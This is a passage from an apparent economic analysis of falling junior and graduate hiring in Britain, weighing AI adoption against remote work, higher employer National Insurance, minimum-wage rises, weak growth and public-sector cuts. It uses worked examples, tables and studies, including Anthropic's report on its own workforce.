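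Vickers says that the effect on employment fell almost entirely on junior posts. If no senior jobs disappeared, a 5.8% fall in junior jobs could reduce the total by 4.5% only if juniors held about 78% of the posts (4.5 ÷ 5.8). Either the study's "junior" category is very broad or senior employment fell as well. This check is rough because the averages for different groups of firms need not add up exactly, but the result should not be read as applying only to people in their first job.

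The fall in hiring probably matters more to applicants than the fall in employment. For example, if 45 people leave a firm of 200 over 18 months and it replaces only 36 of them, it has nine fewer jobs, a fall of 4.5%, but it has made a fifth fewer hires than if it had replaced everyone who left.

LinkedIn is an awkward source for studying young workers because people write their own profiles, update them late or not at all, and are more likely to have one if they work in an office. A graduate who can't find a job may not show up as missing from any firm. Job postings are also an imperfect source, because some employers advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

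The short period before ChatGPT's release is more worrying. The data begin in 2021, so this period lasts less than two years and covers the hiring boom. Exposed and other firms moved together during that unusual time, but this is only limited evidence that they would have continued to do so as the boom ended. Bloomberg Economics also found exposed vacancies falling before the release, whereas Klein Teeselink found no divergence until after it. Both findings can be right if other vacancies were falling at the same rate in 2022.

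The effect was concentrated in well-paid work, which fits the end of the boom at least as well as it fits AI. Technology and finance firms had expanded quickly when borrowing was cheap, then cut back when interest rates rose. Chatbots can also help with much low-paid office work, so if AI were the only cause, some effect should have appeared there too. Schlicht's advert data did show large drops in customer service and administration, which makes the absence of an effect in low-wage work more puzzling. One possible reason is that well-paid staff had better access to AI tools and more freedom to use them.

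The spring of 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, was early for AI to have taken over much work. Official figures that Egan cited as late as January 2026 showed that only 23% of firms used AI, and 4% of those had reduced their workforce because of it. Klein Teeselink offers an explanation that doesn't require much automation. He told Singh that his results "could all just reflect uncertainty", because firms that don't know whether they will need people in a few years may put off recruiting them.

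On that account, AI causes the fall in hiring through employers' expectations. The account would also help explain why British executives reported almost no effect on staff numbers in the central banks' survey, since a finance director who postpones a recruitment round may not think AI has replaced anyone. If the expectations prove wrong, hiring could recover.

### Remote work and AI

Working from home became common in roughly the same occupations that AI could change most. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, of the London School of Economics, compared remote work and AI as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using data on new hires in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Serôdio reports that juniors' share of new hires across the four countries had fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019.

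When Lambert and Schindler analysed AI exposure and suitability for remote work separately, occupations one standard deviation higher in either had a junior share 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points lower by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work hardly changed, but the effect of AI shrank to between −0.4 and +0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

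One argument is that juniors learn more slowly when they work from home and take up more of their managers' time, so firms have less reason to hire them. If so, much of what looks like an AI effect on junior jobs began in 2020 with the shift to home working.

The result is a serious challenge to the AI explanation, but it depends on the few occupations that are easy to do from home and have low exposure to AI, or the reverse. Occupations that are both easy to do from home and highly exposed to AI, such as software development, can't be used to tell which of the two matters.

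The choice of starting year also matters. Lambert and Schindler measured the fall in junior hiring from 2019, before remote work spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll data from November 2022 onwards and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The gap was still about 15 points after they adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure. Remote work may therefore explain more of the change since 2019 than of the change since ChatGPT's release.

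### Employment in exposed occupations

The number of people working in exposed occupations in Britain has not fallen so far. It should eventually fall, along with the number of job adverts, if firms are replacing workers with AI on a large scale. Serôdio reports that employment has grown faster in the most exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Bloomberg Economics found in tax data that several vulnerable industries had more private-sector workers than when ChatGPT appeared.

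Young people's jobs have mostly disappeared elsewhere. According to Serôdio, under-35s account for the whole of the roughly 220,000 fall in payroll jobs since the peak in mid-2024. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, the steepest falls were in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which he describes as the industries with the lowest AI exposure. (Communications is a surprising entry on that list if it includes telecoms and media firms, which employ many office workers.)

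This is strong evidence that AI is not the main reason for the overall fall in youth employment. It is weaker evidence about graduates who want office jobs, because a loss of 20,000 trainee posts in finance would be hard to detect beside the much larger losses in shops and restaurants.

### Where new graduates found work

The Graduate Outcomes survey also records the occupations that graduates entered. Ball compared people who graduated in 2023/24 with those who graduated a year earlier. Among the occupations researchers usually class as highly exposed to AI, fewer new graduates went into coding, management consultancy and human resources, but more became accountants and lawyers, two of the occupations with the biggest increases.

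Accountancy and law are hard to reconcile with the view that AI is removing junior office work in general. McKinsey lists legal and finance professionals among the groups with the largest falls in job adverts, and Anghel reports that adverts for corporate lawyers in London had collapsed. Yet more new graduates were doing these jobs. This may be partly because large law and accountancy firms often recruit trainees a year or more before they start, so people who were working in late 2025 may have been recruited in 2023 or 2024. These professions also have fixed training routes, and a firm that wants qualified accountants in three years' time needs trainees now.

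The pattern was just as mixed in work less exposed to AI. More graduates went into medicine and nursing, and fewer into teaching and housing. Among industries, graduate recruitment fell by far the most in education and in local and central government. Outside the big cities, the areas with the largest falls were mostly in Scotland and the north of England, where many graduates depend on public employers.

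Ball concludes that the year's decline looked more like reduced public-sector recruitment than replacement by AI. This is persuasive for that year, because AI exposure predicts the pattern poorly and the industries with the largest falls all depend on public money. The comparison can't show whether the same explanation holds for the previous cohort, which had a larger fall in professional-level work, because Ball does not break that fall down by occupation. His article also doesn't give the number of graduates behind each change, so a large fall in a small occupation could seem more important than it is.

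### American evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine* in August 2026 with payroll records up to June. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

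The gap arose because employers hired fewer newcomers into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates. These results suggest that the end of the technology boom does not explain the whole gap, at least in America.

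Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a larger difference. It halves the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths to about 9 points, which is only weakly significant. A general slump in demand for graduates could produce this result, as could AI if it mainly replaces knowledge learned at university. The data can't distinguish the two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found some divergence before ChatGPT, and a smaller gap in national surveys than in their payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

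A September 2026 paper by Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found no such gap for recent American graduates. As TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports, they used the government's household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. These graduates' unemployment rate was 7.3% in the summer of 2026, above the 6.3% of 2022 but below the 7.8% of 2024. Fairlie and Wu also compared changes in their employment with changes for non-graduates of the same age and for older graduates, taking account of AI exposure, and found no statistically significant differences.

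The two American studies measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu looked at whether graduates had any job. Suppose 100 graduates once included 60 in jobs exposed to AI, 34 in other jobs and 6 unemployed, and a later group includes 52, 41 and 7. Employment in exposed jobs has fallen by 13%, but the unemployment rate has risen by only one percentage point, which a survey could easily miss. Fairlie and Wu's household survey also includes far fewer young people than the payroll records Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, so it can't rule out a moderate effect.

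The same difference appears in the British evidence. Adverts for jobs exposed to AI fell sharply, while the unemployment rate among recent graduates rose by less than a percentage point. Some graduates who would have taken those jobs presumably took work they had not planned on.

Researchers can avoid exposure scores by studying firms that adopt a particular tool. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026) examined firms that bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Firms that buy such software may already be planning to recruit less, so the researchers used an instrument based on procurement. An instrument is a factor that makes a firm more likely to buy the tool but is otherwise unrelated to its hiring.

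They found that adoption reduced technical hiring without increasing departures, and mainly affected junior workers in coding-heavy roles. Junior hiring did not fall in all technical roles, and coding-heavy roles did not see larger falls across all grades. Scheduled contract reviews, which a firm might hold at the same point in its budget cycle, had no effect on hiring. This is better evidence of cause than any of the British comparisons, but it applies only to programmers. British adverts, the King's College London paper and the Graduate Outcomes survey also agree most closely on this group.

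## How much of the fall comes from payroll costs and a weak economy?

A weak economy may account for about half of the recent rise in the share of young people outside work and education, and higher payroll costs may account for a smaller part. The April 2025 rise in employer National Insurance came more than two years after youth employment began to fall, and employers pay almost none of the tax on workers under 21. Minimum wages have risen fastest for teenagers, but researchers can't yet tell whether many of them lost jobs as a result. Neither cost is likely to explain most of the drop in graduate adverts. The tax rise may help explain why British firms in Morgan Stanley's first survey recruited so few people.

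### The rise in employer National Insurance

Employers pay National Insurance as a percentage of each employee's wages above a threshold. According to the government's policy paper, *Changes to the Class 1 National Insurance Contributions Secondary Threshold* (2024), the rate went up from 13.8% to 15% on 6 April 2025 and the threshold fell from £9,100 a year to £5,000. The explanatory notes to the *National Insurance Contributions (Secondary Class 1 Contributions) Act 2025* give the same new figures. For a graduate on £33,000, the employer's bill changed as follows:

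before: (£33,000 − £9,100) × 0.138 = £3,298

after: (£33,000 − £5,000) × 0.15 = £4,200

The graduate costs £902 a year more, which raises the combined cost of salary and tax by about 2.5%. At any salary above £9,100, the increase is £506 plus 1.2% of pay. The fixed £506 is a larger share of a small wage, so the change raises costs proportionally most for low-paid and part-time jobs.

| Employee aged 21 or over | Annual pay (£) | Tax before (£) | Tax after (£) | Increase (£) | Increase as share of pay (%) |
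|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time shop assistant | 10,000 | 124 | 750 | 626 | 6.3 |
| Full-time shop assistant | 24,000 | 2,056 | 2,850 | 794 | 3.3 |
| Graduate trainee | 33,000 | 3,298 | 4,200 | 902 | 2.7 |
| Experienced manager | 60,000 | 7,024 | 8,250 | 1,226 | 2.0 |

These sums leave out the Employment Allowance, a discount on an employer's yearly National Insurance bill, which the government raised from £5,000 to £10,500 at the same time. An eligible firm with six staff on £33,000 each now pays slightly less than before, and one with five saves almost £1,000 a year. Hiring a seventh employee on the same salary still costs the first firm £902 a year more than before. The government expected 940,000 employers to pay more, 250,000 to pay less and 820,000 to see no change. Very small firms therefore had less reason than large ones to stop recruiting.

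### Younger workers and apprentices

Employers pay no National Insurance on the first £50,270 of annual pay for a worker under 21. The government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2025 to 2026* gives the same limit for apprentices under 25, though *Rates and allowances*, another official page, restricts this to "certain apprentices". The April 2025 change left both reliefs in place. A supermarket therefore pays no more tax than before to employ an 18-year-old, but may pay several hundred pounds more for a 22-year-old in the same job.

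Nearly all university graduates are 21 or over when they start work, so the first relief rarely applies to graduate schemes. The second makes apprentices more attractive to employers. An employer that hires a 22-year-old apprentice on £33,000 instead of a graduate of the same age and pay now saves £4,200 a year in tax, up from £3,298.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, concludes in *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026) that the tax rise is unlikely to be the primary cause of the fall in youth employment. If it were, most of the fall should have occurred at ages 21 to 24, and it should have begun after the government announced the change in October 2024. Payroll records show that employment fell over four times as far among 22- to 24-year-olds as among those aged 18 to 21, which fits the expected age pattern fairly well. But employment at the affected ages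 had been declining gradually since the end of 2022, with no obvious change in the trend either when the government announced the tax rise or when employers began paying it.

Recruitment at large employers fits the tax explanation better. ISE members hired 8% fewer graduates and 8% more apprentices in the 2024/25 cycle, while the tax advantage of hiring apprentices was growing, and their graduate hiring then levelled off. A one-off rise in costs could cause a single drop like that. But it poorly explains the 45.6% fall in graduate adverts that Adzuna reported between July 2025 and July 2026, because employers were paying the higher tax in both months.

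*Take a chance on me* (Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Resolution Foundation think tank, estimates that about 7,000 more young people would have been in work in 2025/26 if the government had kept the old threshold for under-25s. Abolishing the tax for everyone under 25 would have added only 38,000, at a cost of £5.1 billion. Both figures come from a model that assumes how strongly employers respond to costs, and the 7,000 excludes the effect of the higher rate. But they suggest the tax rise removed thousands of young people's jobs, not hundreds of thousands.

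### The minimum wage

In April 2026 the minimum wage for people aged 21 and over rose by 4.1%, from £12.21 to £12.71 an hour. The rate for those aged 18 to 20 rose by 8.5%, from £10.00 to £10.85. The increases and new rates are from the government's announcement, *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* (2026), and the previous rates are from Business Wales' *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates 2026*.

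Cominetti (2026) points out in *Is the minimum wage to blame for falling youth employment?* that average weekly earnings rose by 24% between April 2022 and April 2026, while the adult minimum wage rose by 34% and the rate for 18- to 20-year-olds by 59%. Relative to average pay, the adult minimum therefore rose by 8% and the youth rate by 28%.

The government wants the two rates to converge eventually but has paused the process. All rates will rise by 3.9% in April 2027, a decision Cominetti (2026) welcomed in *It's good to be flexible*. The adult rate will then be £13.21 (HM Treasury, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

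Most graduate schemes pay well above these rates, so the rates don't affect them directly. A graduate on £33,000 who works 37.5 hours a week earns about £16.92 an hour, a third more than the adult minimum. Some smaller employers pay closer to the minimum. A charity that paid a new graduate £24,000 in 2025 was paying £12.31 an hour, and had to add £785 a year in April 2026 to stay within the law.

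Shops, pubs and restaurants have many more staff on or near the minimum wage. Cominetti reports that retail, wholesale and hospitality together provide two in five youth jobs. Retail and wholesale have been losing jobs since 2022, and hospitality since 2023. Higher wages may be the reason, but online shopping, automated warehouses and changes in how people spend their evenings could have had the same effect. Higher-paying industries have also been losing jobs recently, which a higher minimum wage would not explain.

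The payroll records give a mixed picture by age.

| Age | Did the employer's tax go up in 2025? | Rise in minimum wage after inflation, 2024 and 2025 (%) | Change in employment rate, 2022 to 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | No | 18 and 13 | −7.3 |
| 18 to 21 | Only at 21 | 12 and 12 (ages 18 to 20) | −1.1 |
| 22 to 24 | Yes | 7 and 3 (ages 23 and over) | −4.8 |

If the minimum wage were the main cause, employment should have fallen less in older age groups. The youngest group fits this pattern, though the IFS thinks part of its decline may be in weekend jobs alongside school. But employment fell more among people in their early twenties than among 18- to 20-year-olds, even though the younger of these two groups had much larger pay rises.

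The IFS also looked at 2021, when the minimum wage rose by 7% after inflation for 23-year-olds and not at all for 22-year-olds. Employment at the two ages continued to move together. For the 2024 and 2025 increases, the IFS compared regions where many young people earn the minimum with regions where fewer do, but the wage data were too noisy to show whether the effect was sizeable. The effect could well be small, since many employers already paid young staff more than the legal minimum for their age.

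Cominetti and colleagues estimate that 16- to 20-year-olds lost about 15,000 jobs compared with a scenario in which youth rates had stayed at their 2023 share of the adult rate. Adding the 7,000 from the National Insurance threshold gives 22,000. The IFS found that the share of all 16- to 24-year-olds in payroll jobs fell by 4.3 percentage points in the three years to December 2025. In a population of about 7.5 million, that is more than 320,000 people, so the two policies would account for about 7% of the fall.

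The true share is probably higher, because the 22,000 excludes the increases in the tax rate and the adult minimum wage, and employers may react more strongly to costs when business is poor. But the estimates would have to be several times too low for these policies to explain most of the fall.

Some people give wages more weight. Catherine Mann, who helps set interest rates at the Bank of England, named the youth minimum wage as a contributing factor in youth unemployment (GPA, *Bank of England links minimum wage increase to youth unemployment*, 2026). Nearly half of employers surveyed by the recruitment industry body REC expected higher costs if youth rates moved closer to the adult rate (IBTimes UK, *Equal Pay for Under-21s Faces Pushback as Employers Warn Over Entry-Level Jobs*, 2026). However, employers that expect higher costs may raise prices or accept lower profits instead of cutting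 jobs.

### Slow growth

A slowdown reduces recruitment even at firms that dismiss nobody. If 15 people a year leave a company of 100 and it wants to grow by three people, it needs 18 recruits. If it stops growing, it needs only 15, a sixth fewer. Young people suffer most because more of them are looking for a first job.

Cominetti and Slaughter (2025), in *Labour Market Outlook Q4 2025*, found that the steady rise in unemployment over the previous year was consistent with sluggish growth and higher labour costs, particularly National Insurance. But youth employment was already falling in 2023, when employment among 25- to 64-year-olds reached a new high. The National Insurance rise may therefore have more to do with the general weakness of the labour market in 2025 than with the earlier fall among young people.

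The IFS estimated how much of the rise in the NEET rate an ordinary slowdown would produce. Between 2006 and 2022, each percentage-point rise in the adult unemployment rate was associated with a 1.5-point rise in the NEET rate. By 2025 the NEET rate was about one point higher than this pattern implied. It had risen by about two points since 2022, so the slowdown seems to explain roughly half of the increase. In a separate analysis cited by the IFS, the Resolution Foundation attributed just over half of the rise since 2019 to the state of the economy.

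The weak economy may explain less than half of the fall. When the IFS used adult employment from payroll records instead of the unemployment survey, the unexplained part grew to over two points, leaving little for the slowdown to explain. In a normal downturn, youth employment would also fall more in regions where adult employment fell more, but this happened only among people aged 22 to 24. Many new graduates are in that age group, so the weak economy may matter more for them than for teenagers.

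Cominetti thinks worsening health explains much of the part of the fall that the slowdown doesn't, so that part isn't necessarily due to AI or payroll costs. The IFS found that a larger share of people aged 18 to 24 were on out-of-work benefits in 2025 than in 2022, and that over half of the growth was in benefits that don't require a job search.

A general slowdown should affect graduates and non-graduates alike, whereas AI that mainly replaced junior professional work should affect graduates more. The IFS compared the NEET rates of graduates and non-graduates who had left education within the past two years, and found no change in the usual relationship since 2022. That counts against a large AI effect specific to graduates, but the test isn't very sensitive. The survey had only around 450 NEET respondents in late 2022, and only some of them had left education recently. AI could also have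 reduced graduate jobs while minimum wages reduced others, leaving the relationship unchanged.

Janine Chamberlin, the head of LinkedIn in Britain, also blames the economy. In June 2026, Koopman reported LinkedIn figures showing that hiring had fallen 10% in a year and was 24% below its pre-pandemic level. In London, where many firms are sensitive to interest rates, it had fallen 32% since January 2019. Chamberlin said that the jobs most exposed to AI were not the ones declining fastest.

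This is hard to reconcile with the studies of job adverts, which found that adverts for exposed jobs fell further than others. Part of the difference may come from measuring hiring instead of adverts, or from starting in 2019 instead of at the 2022 peak. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sells AI software and has an interest in the answer. Still, London's slump began after the 2022 peak, when higher interest rates were already squeezing its firms.

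Employers tend to name costs more often than AI. IBTimes UK, reporting Adzuna's July figures, gave cost control rather than AI as the main reason for reduced graduate hiring. In the Open University's survey, more than half of the employers that had cut early-career recruitment did not name AI as a factor. But "cost control" is vague, since a firm can use AI to control its costs.

### Public-sector recruitment

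Charlie Ball attributes the latest decline in graduate outcomes mainly to schools and government hiring less. By his account, graduate work is becoming more concentrated in the biggest cities, and openings are shrinking in places where public employers provide many of the professional jobs.

Ball also looked for convincing evidence that employers were commonly replacing graduates with AI, and found none. The explanation applies to only part of the public sector, because more graduates went into medicine and nursing. Further study also fell, which is hard to explain because more graduates usually stay in education when jobs are scarce.

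Public-sector cuts can explain some of the decline among people who graduated in 2023/24, whose jobs Ball examined. They do much less to explain the fall in graduate adverts in 2026, which came after those graduates had been surveyed. They also can't explain the British results in Morgan Stanley's first survey, which covered commercial industries such as retail, property and car-making.

### Britain's weak hiring in the Morgan Stanley survey

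The 12 months that executives described in the first survey probably included at least six months of higher National Insurance costs. American firms faced no comparable tax rise.

British firms cut about as many posts as most of their foreign counterparts but created fewer. This may be because American companies could spend their savings from AI on new staff, while British ones needed theirs to pay their tax bills. Invezz's *AI-driven job cuts accelerate globally as UK becomes early warning* similarly suggests that British firms are keeping their gains from AI to offset rising expenses. This is only an interpretation, because the published results don't show what firms did with the money.

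Results from other countries give some reason to doubt that payroll costs and a weak economy explain the fall. Japanese firms hired only slightly more than British ones, even though they didn't face Britain's tax rise. German firms hired considerably more, although Germany's economy was also weak.

The tax rise also looks too small to explain the whole gap. It added 2.5 to 3% to the cost of employing a typical full-time junior, while new hires in Britain were four percentage points below the average for the other countries. In the model that Cominetti and colleagues used, abolishing employer National Insurance for under-25s would raise youth employment by only about 1%, partly because under-21s are already exempt. If employers respond similarly to the cost of older workers, the tax explains a small part of the gap.

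The wider hiring slump could explain more of it, especially if executives counted everyone they had recruited rather than only those hired because of AI. A 10% fall in a year, like the one in LinkedIn's figures, would cut a hiring rate of 17% to about 15%, the rate British firms reported.

### When costs and AI act together

Higher payroll costs can also be the reason a firm turns to AI. Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage firm in Chelmsford, said the rising cost of staff was driving more small businesses to use AI and outsourcing, in a comment carried by Insurance Journal. (For the very smallest firms, that pressure would have to come mainly from wages, since the larger Employment Allowance protected many of them from the tax rise.)

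Suppose software could do a junior analyst's work for £37,000 a year, including the time other staff spend checking it. Before April 2025, a graduate on a £33,000 salary cost less than that, at £36,298 including payroll tax. The same graduate now costs £37,200, so the company replaces the post with software. It would have kept the post if either the tax had not risen or the software had not existed.

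The next table uses invented figures for 100 junior posts to show what this does to any attempt to divide up the blame.

| | Old tax | Higher tax |
|---|---|---|
| Posts left without AI | 100 | 97 |
| Posts left with AI | 94 | 85 |

The higher tax alone removes three posts and AI alone removes six, but together they remove 15, so another six disappear only when both are present. AI's share of the losses is 40% if those six count towards the tax and 80% if they count towards AI. Better data could show how many losses depend on both causes, but not how to divide those losses between them.

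On graduate schemes, the shared group is probably small, because the tax rise changes the decision only where the cost of using AI is in a narrow band, between £36,298 and £37,200 in the example. The cost of young staff has risen much more in shops and restaurants. A self-service ordering screen that would have paid for itself in two years by replacing work at the 2022 youth rate would do so in about 15 months at the 2026 rate, assuming the same price. But these machines have little to do with the AI that can draft a report or write code.

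Researchers could use the exemption for under-21s to test how far the tax and AI reinforce each other. They could compare workers just under 21 with those just over it, in jobs with high and low exposure to AI, before and after April 2025. If only the tax mattered, employment should have fallen for the older group in both kinds of job. If only AI mattered, it should have fallen for both age groups in exposed jobs. If each made the other's effect worse, it should have fallen especially sharply for the older group in exposed jobs. The test would suit call centres and junior office work better than graduate schemes, which employ very few people under 21.

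## Why might firms that adopt AI cut junior posts first, and what follows later?

Firms that adopt AI may cut junior posts first because juniors do much of the routine work that AI can take over, and because checking its output takes experience. Junior posts can also shrink fastest without anyone deciding to cut them, if a firm stops replacing people who leave and juniors leave most often. This explanation fits the British firms in Morgan Stanley's first survey, which left an unusually high number of posts unfilled.

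Firms that take on fewer beginners now may run short of experienced staff in several years, a risk that the governor of the Bank of England has raised. Each firm may have little reason to prevent such a shortage, because its competitors can hire the people it trains.

### Routine work

New recruits to office jobs often start with tasks that are simple to explain, such as summarising documents, updating spreadsheets and drafting standard letters. Soundararajan, in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, describes this as a bargain in which juniors did the routine work in return for mentoring and a path to expertise. Employers have less reason to offer that bargain if software can do the work.

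A firm can cut posts even if AI does only part of a job. Suppose juniors spend half their time on routine tasks, seniors spend a fifth, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The firm saves a quarter of its juniors' hours and a tenth of its seniors' hours. If the amount of work stays the same, three juniors can do the work of four, and nine seniors can do the work of ten.

Senior staff can also take work back from juniors. A solicitor who used to ask a trainee to summarise 40 contracts can now give the contracts to a chatbot and check its summary. Schlicht cites research by Friebel and colleagues suggesting that firms may be changing from a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom, to a diamond, with fewer juniors and more experienced staff in the middle. Remote working may have started this change.

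The British evidence for this explanation is indirect. The steep falls in adverts for administrative and customer service jobs fit it, since these jobs are largely scheduling, correspondence and routine information processing, but the figures don't separate junior posts from senior ones. Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026) reports that US unemployment among 22- to 27-year-olds has risen most since 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as analysts and accountants, though the pattern weakens when the bank uses its own measures of automation.

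Many entry-level jobs, such as stacking supermarket shelves, also involve little work that a chatbot could do. This may be why one index of AI exposure gives entry-level jobs a lower average score than mid-level jobs. The explanation for why firms might cut junior posts first applies mainly to office work.

### Checking the software's work

Somebody has to decide what to ask an AI system for, notice its mistakes and take responsibility for the result. An experienced accountant may see at once that a forecast has left out a tax bill, but a trainee may miss it, and then the accountant has to check the trainee's work as well as the software's. Experienced staff therefore have to divide their time between supervising beginners and supervising AI systems.

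Job adverts suggest that firms building up their use of AI have looked mainly for experienced people to do it. KPMG, the accountancy and consulting firm, found that adverts asking for AI skills in Britain and the United States grew by 57% between January 2024 and January 2026. Entry-level adverts asking for those skills fell by 12%, while executive ones grew nearly sixfold. There were probably few executive adverts of this kind to begin with, though, and employers may not ask graduates for AI skills that they assume most of them have.

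### When firms stop replacing leavers

A firm that freezes recruitment loses posts wherever people happen to leave. The figures below are invented, with junior posts assumed to turn over about three times as fast as senior ones.

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at the start of the year | 200 | 800 |
| Yearly turnover (%) | 25 | 8 |
| Posts left empty | 50 | 64 |
| Posts at the end of the year | 150 | 736 |
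| Fall (%) | 25 | 8 |

Junior posts shrink three times as fast as senior posts, though nobody targeted them. They made up a fifth of all posts at the start but 44% of those lost.

More senior than junior posts disappear in this example (64 compared with 50), so juniors come first only if groups are ranked by rate of loss. If Morgan Stanley ranked them by rate, differences in turnover could produce its early-career finding even if AI were no better at junior work than at senior work.

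Promotions make the effect much larger. If the firm fills its 64 empty senior posts by promoting juniors, it keeps all 800 seniors and has only 86 juniors left, a fall of 57%. Its total headcount is the same as in the table. Applicants fare even worse, because the firm used to recruit 50 beginners a year and now recruits none.

The bank's surveys and the British panel both suggest that firms often shrink in this way. Neither source gives turnover by level of experience, so it is unclear how much faster British juniors leave than senior staff.

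A recruitment freeze affects juniors in the same way whether the firm imposes it because of AI, payroll costs or poor sales, so the fact that juniors lose out first is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

Turnover can't fully explain why firms cut junior posts first, though. When American firms bought an AI coding assistant, their junior hiring fell in coding-heavy roles but not in all technical roles. A general hiring freeze should have reduced both.

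### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a study of its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Hiring freezes and turnover can't explain these results, because the company was growing very quickly.

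The number of junior technical staff almost certainly rose. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, reports that the company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. For every 100 employees at the start, about 13 were technical juniors (61% × 21%). By the end, those 100 employees had become 300, including about 24 technical juniors (56% × 14% × 300). The periods don't match exactly, but the company was clearly still adding juniors, though more slowly than other staff.

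Junior hiring may have fallen in absolute terms. Juniors' share of technical hires dropped from 27% to 9%, so Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to keep the number of junior technical hires the same. The study reports that technical hiring grew, but the published excerpts don't include the amount.

In April 2026, around a third of managers running machine-learning teams and a fifth of those running software teams said they were hiring less because of AI. A majority said they were looking for different skills. Wilmers and colleagues found that managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgement over technical expertise, which fits the idea that AI benefits workers who can supervise it.

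Supervision had become a large part of the work. By August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human input) worked six hours under employees' direction for every hour worked by a person. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for somebody to respond. When human attention is that scarce, a manager may be reluctant to use it to train a beginner.

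There are good reasons not to expect the same at a typical British employer. Anthropic's staff know the technology unusually well, and many of them write software, one of the things AI does best. The company can also attract experienced engineers whom a smaller firm might struggle to recruit. It may not be typical even of AI developers. *AI-Builders and Junior Roles* (Gruzinskas, 2026) found that companies building AI hire proportionally more junior office workers than similar companies do.

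Anthropic also sells the product whose effects it measured. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays criticism from the Guardian by the Yale social scientist Julián Posada, who said that outside auditors had not assessed the study and that it reflected the view of a company that wanted to sell shares. The company released no raw data, so other researchers can't check the figures.

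Anthropic's non-technical departments may be a better guide for most employers. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the full study, reports little change there, with juniors at 26% of hires and 25% of staff by mid-2026. Non-technical employees also used agents, for example to monitor email and prepare for meetings. Even at a company that uses AI this heavily, the junior share fell only in technical work.

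### Reasons to keep hiring beginners

AI could also make juniors better value. It can help inexperienced staff do work that used to require more knowledge, and they cost much less to employ. In the invented example below, AI raises the output of a graduate on £33,000 by 30% and that of a manager on £60,000 by 10%. The cost of employing each includes payroll tax.

| | Graduate | Experienced manager |
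|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost (£) | 37,200 | 68,250 |
| Cases handled without AI | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per case without AI (£) | 372 | 341 |
| Cases handled with AI | 130 | 220 |
| Cost per case with AI (£) | 286 | 310 |

Without AI, a case costs the firm less if a manager handles it, but AI makes the graduate cheaper. The firm may still employ fewer graduates, because eight can now do the work that used to take ten. It will need more only if it attracts more business or gives them cases that managers used to handle.

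In *The Junior-Gap Paradox*, Ellison argues that firms have been cutting entry-level roles even as AI makes less experienced workers more productive. Both can be true because an employer considers how much work it needs done and how much time supervision takes, as well as how much each junior produces.

Law firms are an example of the more hopeful outcome. According to Morgan Stanley's April report, they still hire junior associates in large numbers, although they now use AI widely for drafting, review and research. Many people had expected this to eliminate thousands of junior legal jobs, but firms still need people to interpret, negotiate and carry out the final review. This is consistent with the British graduate survey, in which more new graduates had become lawyers. It is some evidence that a junior job can survive the automation of its main tasks, though it doesn't show how many associates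 the firms would have hired without AI.

Employers can also redesign junior jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* finds that firms have considerably changed the tasks in job adverts, and notes that they can adapt to AI this way without reducing total hiring. According to SocialTalent's *The Junior Job Is Not Gone*, IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, after rewriting its junior roles to focus on analysis, problem-solving and overseeing AI. This was only one company's plan, and IBM also sells AI services.

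British employers mostly expect to redesign junior jobs too. ISE surveyed 144 employers in January and February 2026 for its annual report on how they train new staff. It found that 87% expected AI to reshape graduate and apprentice roles, with 58% expecting minor changes and 29% significant ones. Times Higher Education's *Employers fear graduates lack adaptability as AI reshapes work* (2026) reports that 43% of employers had informally adapted their roles by then, while 56% reported no changes.

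The ISE summarises its findings as "reshaped not replaced", but most of its members expected to replace some jobs. The Global Recruiter's *Impact of AI on entry-level roles assessed* gives their expectations for the next three years:

| Entry-level roles that AI will replace | Employers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 1 to 10% | 42 |
| More than 10% | 18 |

If employers in the middle group replaced 5% of their entry-level roles and those in the last group replaced 20%, the average across all employers would be 5.7% over three years. That is less than the 8% fall in graduate hiring that ISE members reported for 2025 alone. These members don't expect AI to cause a collapse in junior jobs, but the average counts each employer equally, so more jobs could be lost if the largest recruiters were the ones that expected to replace the most roles.

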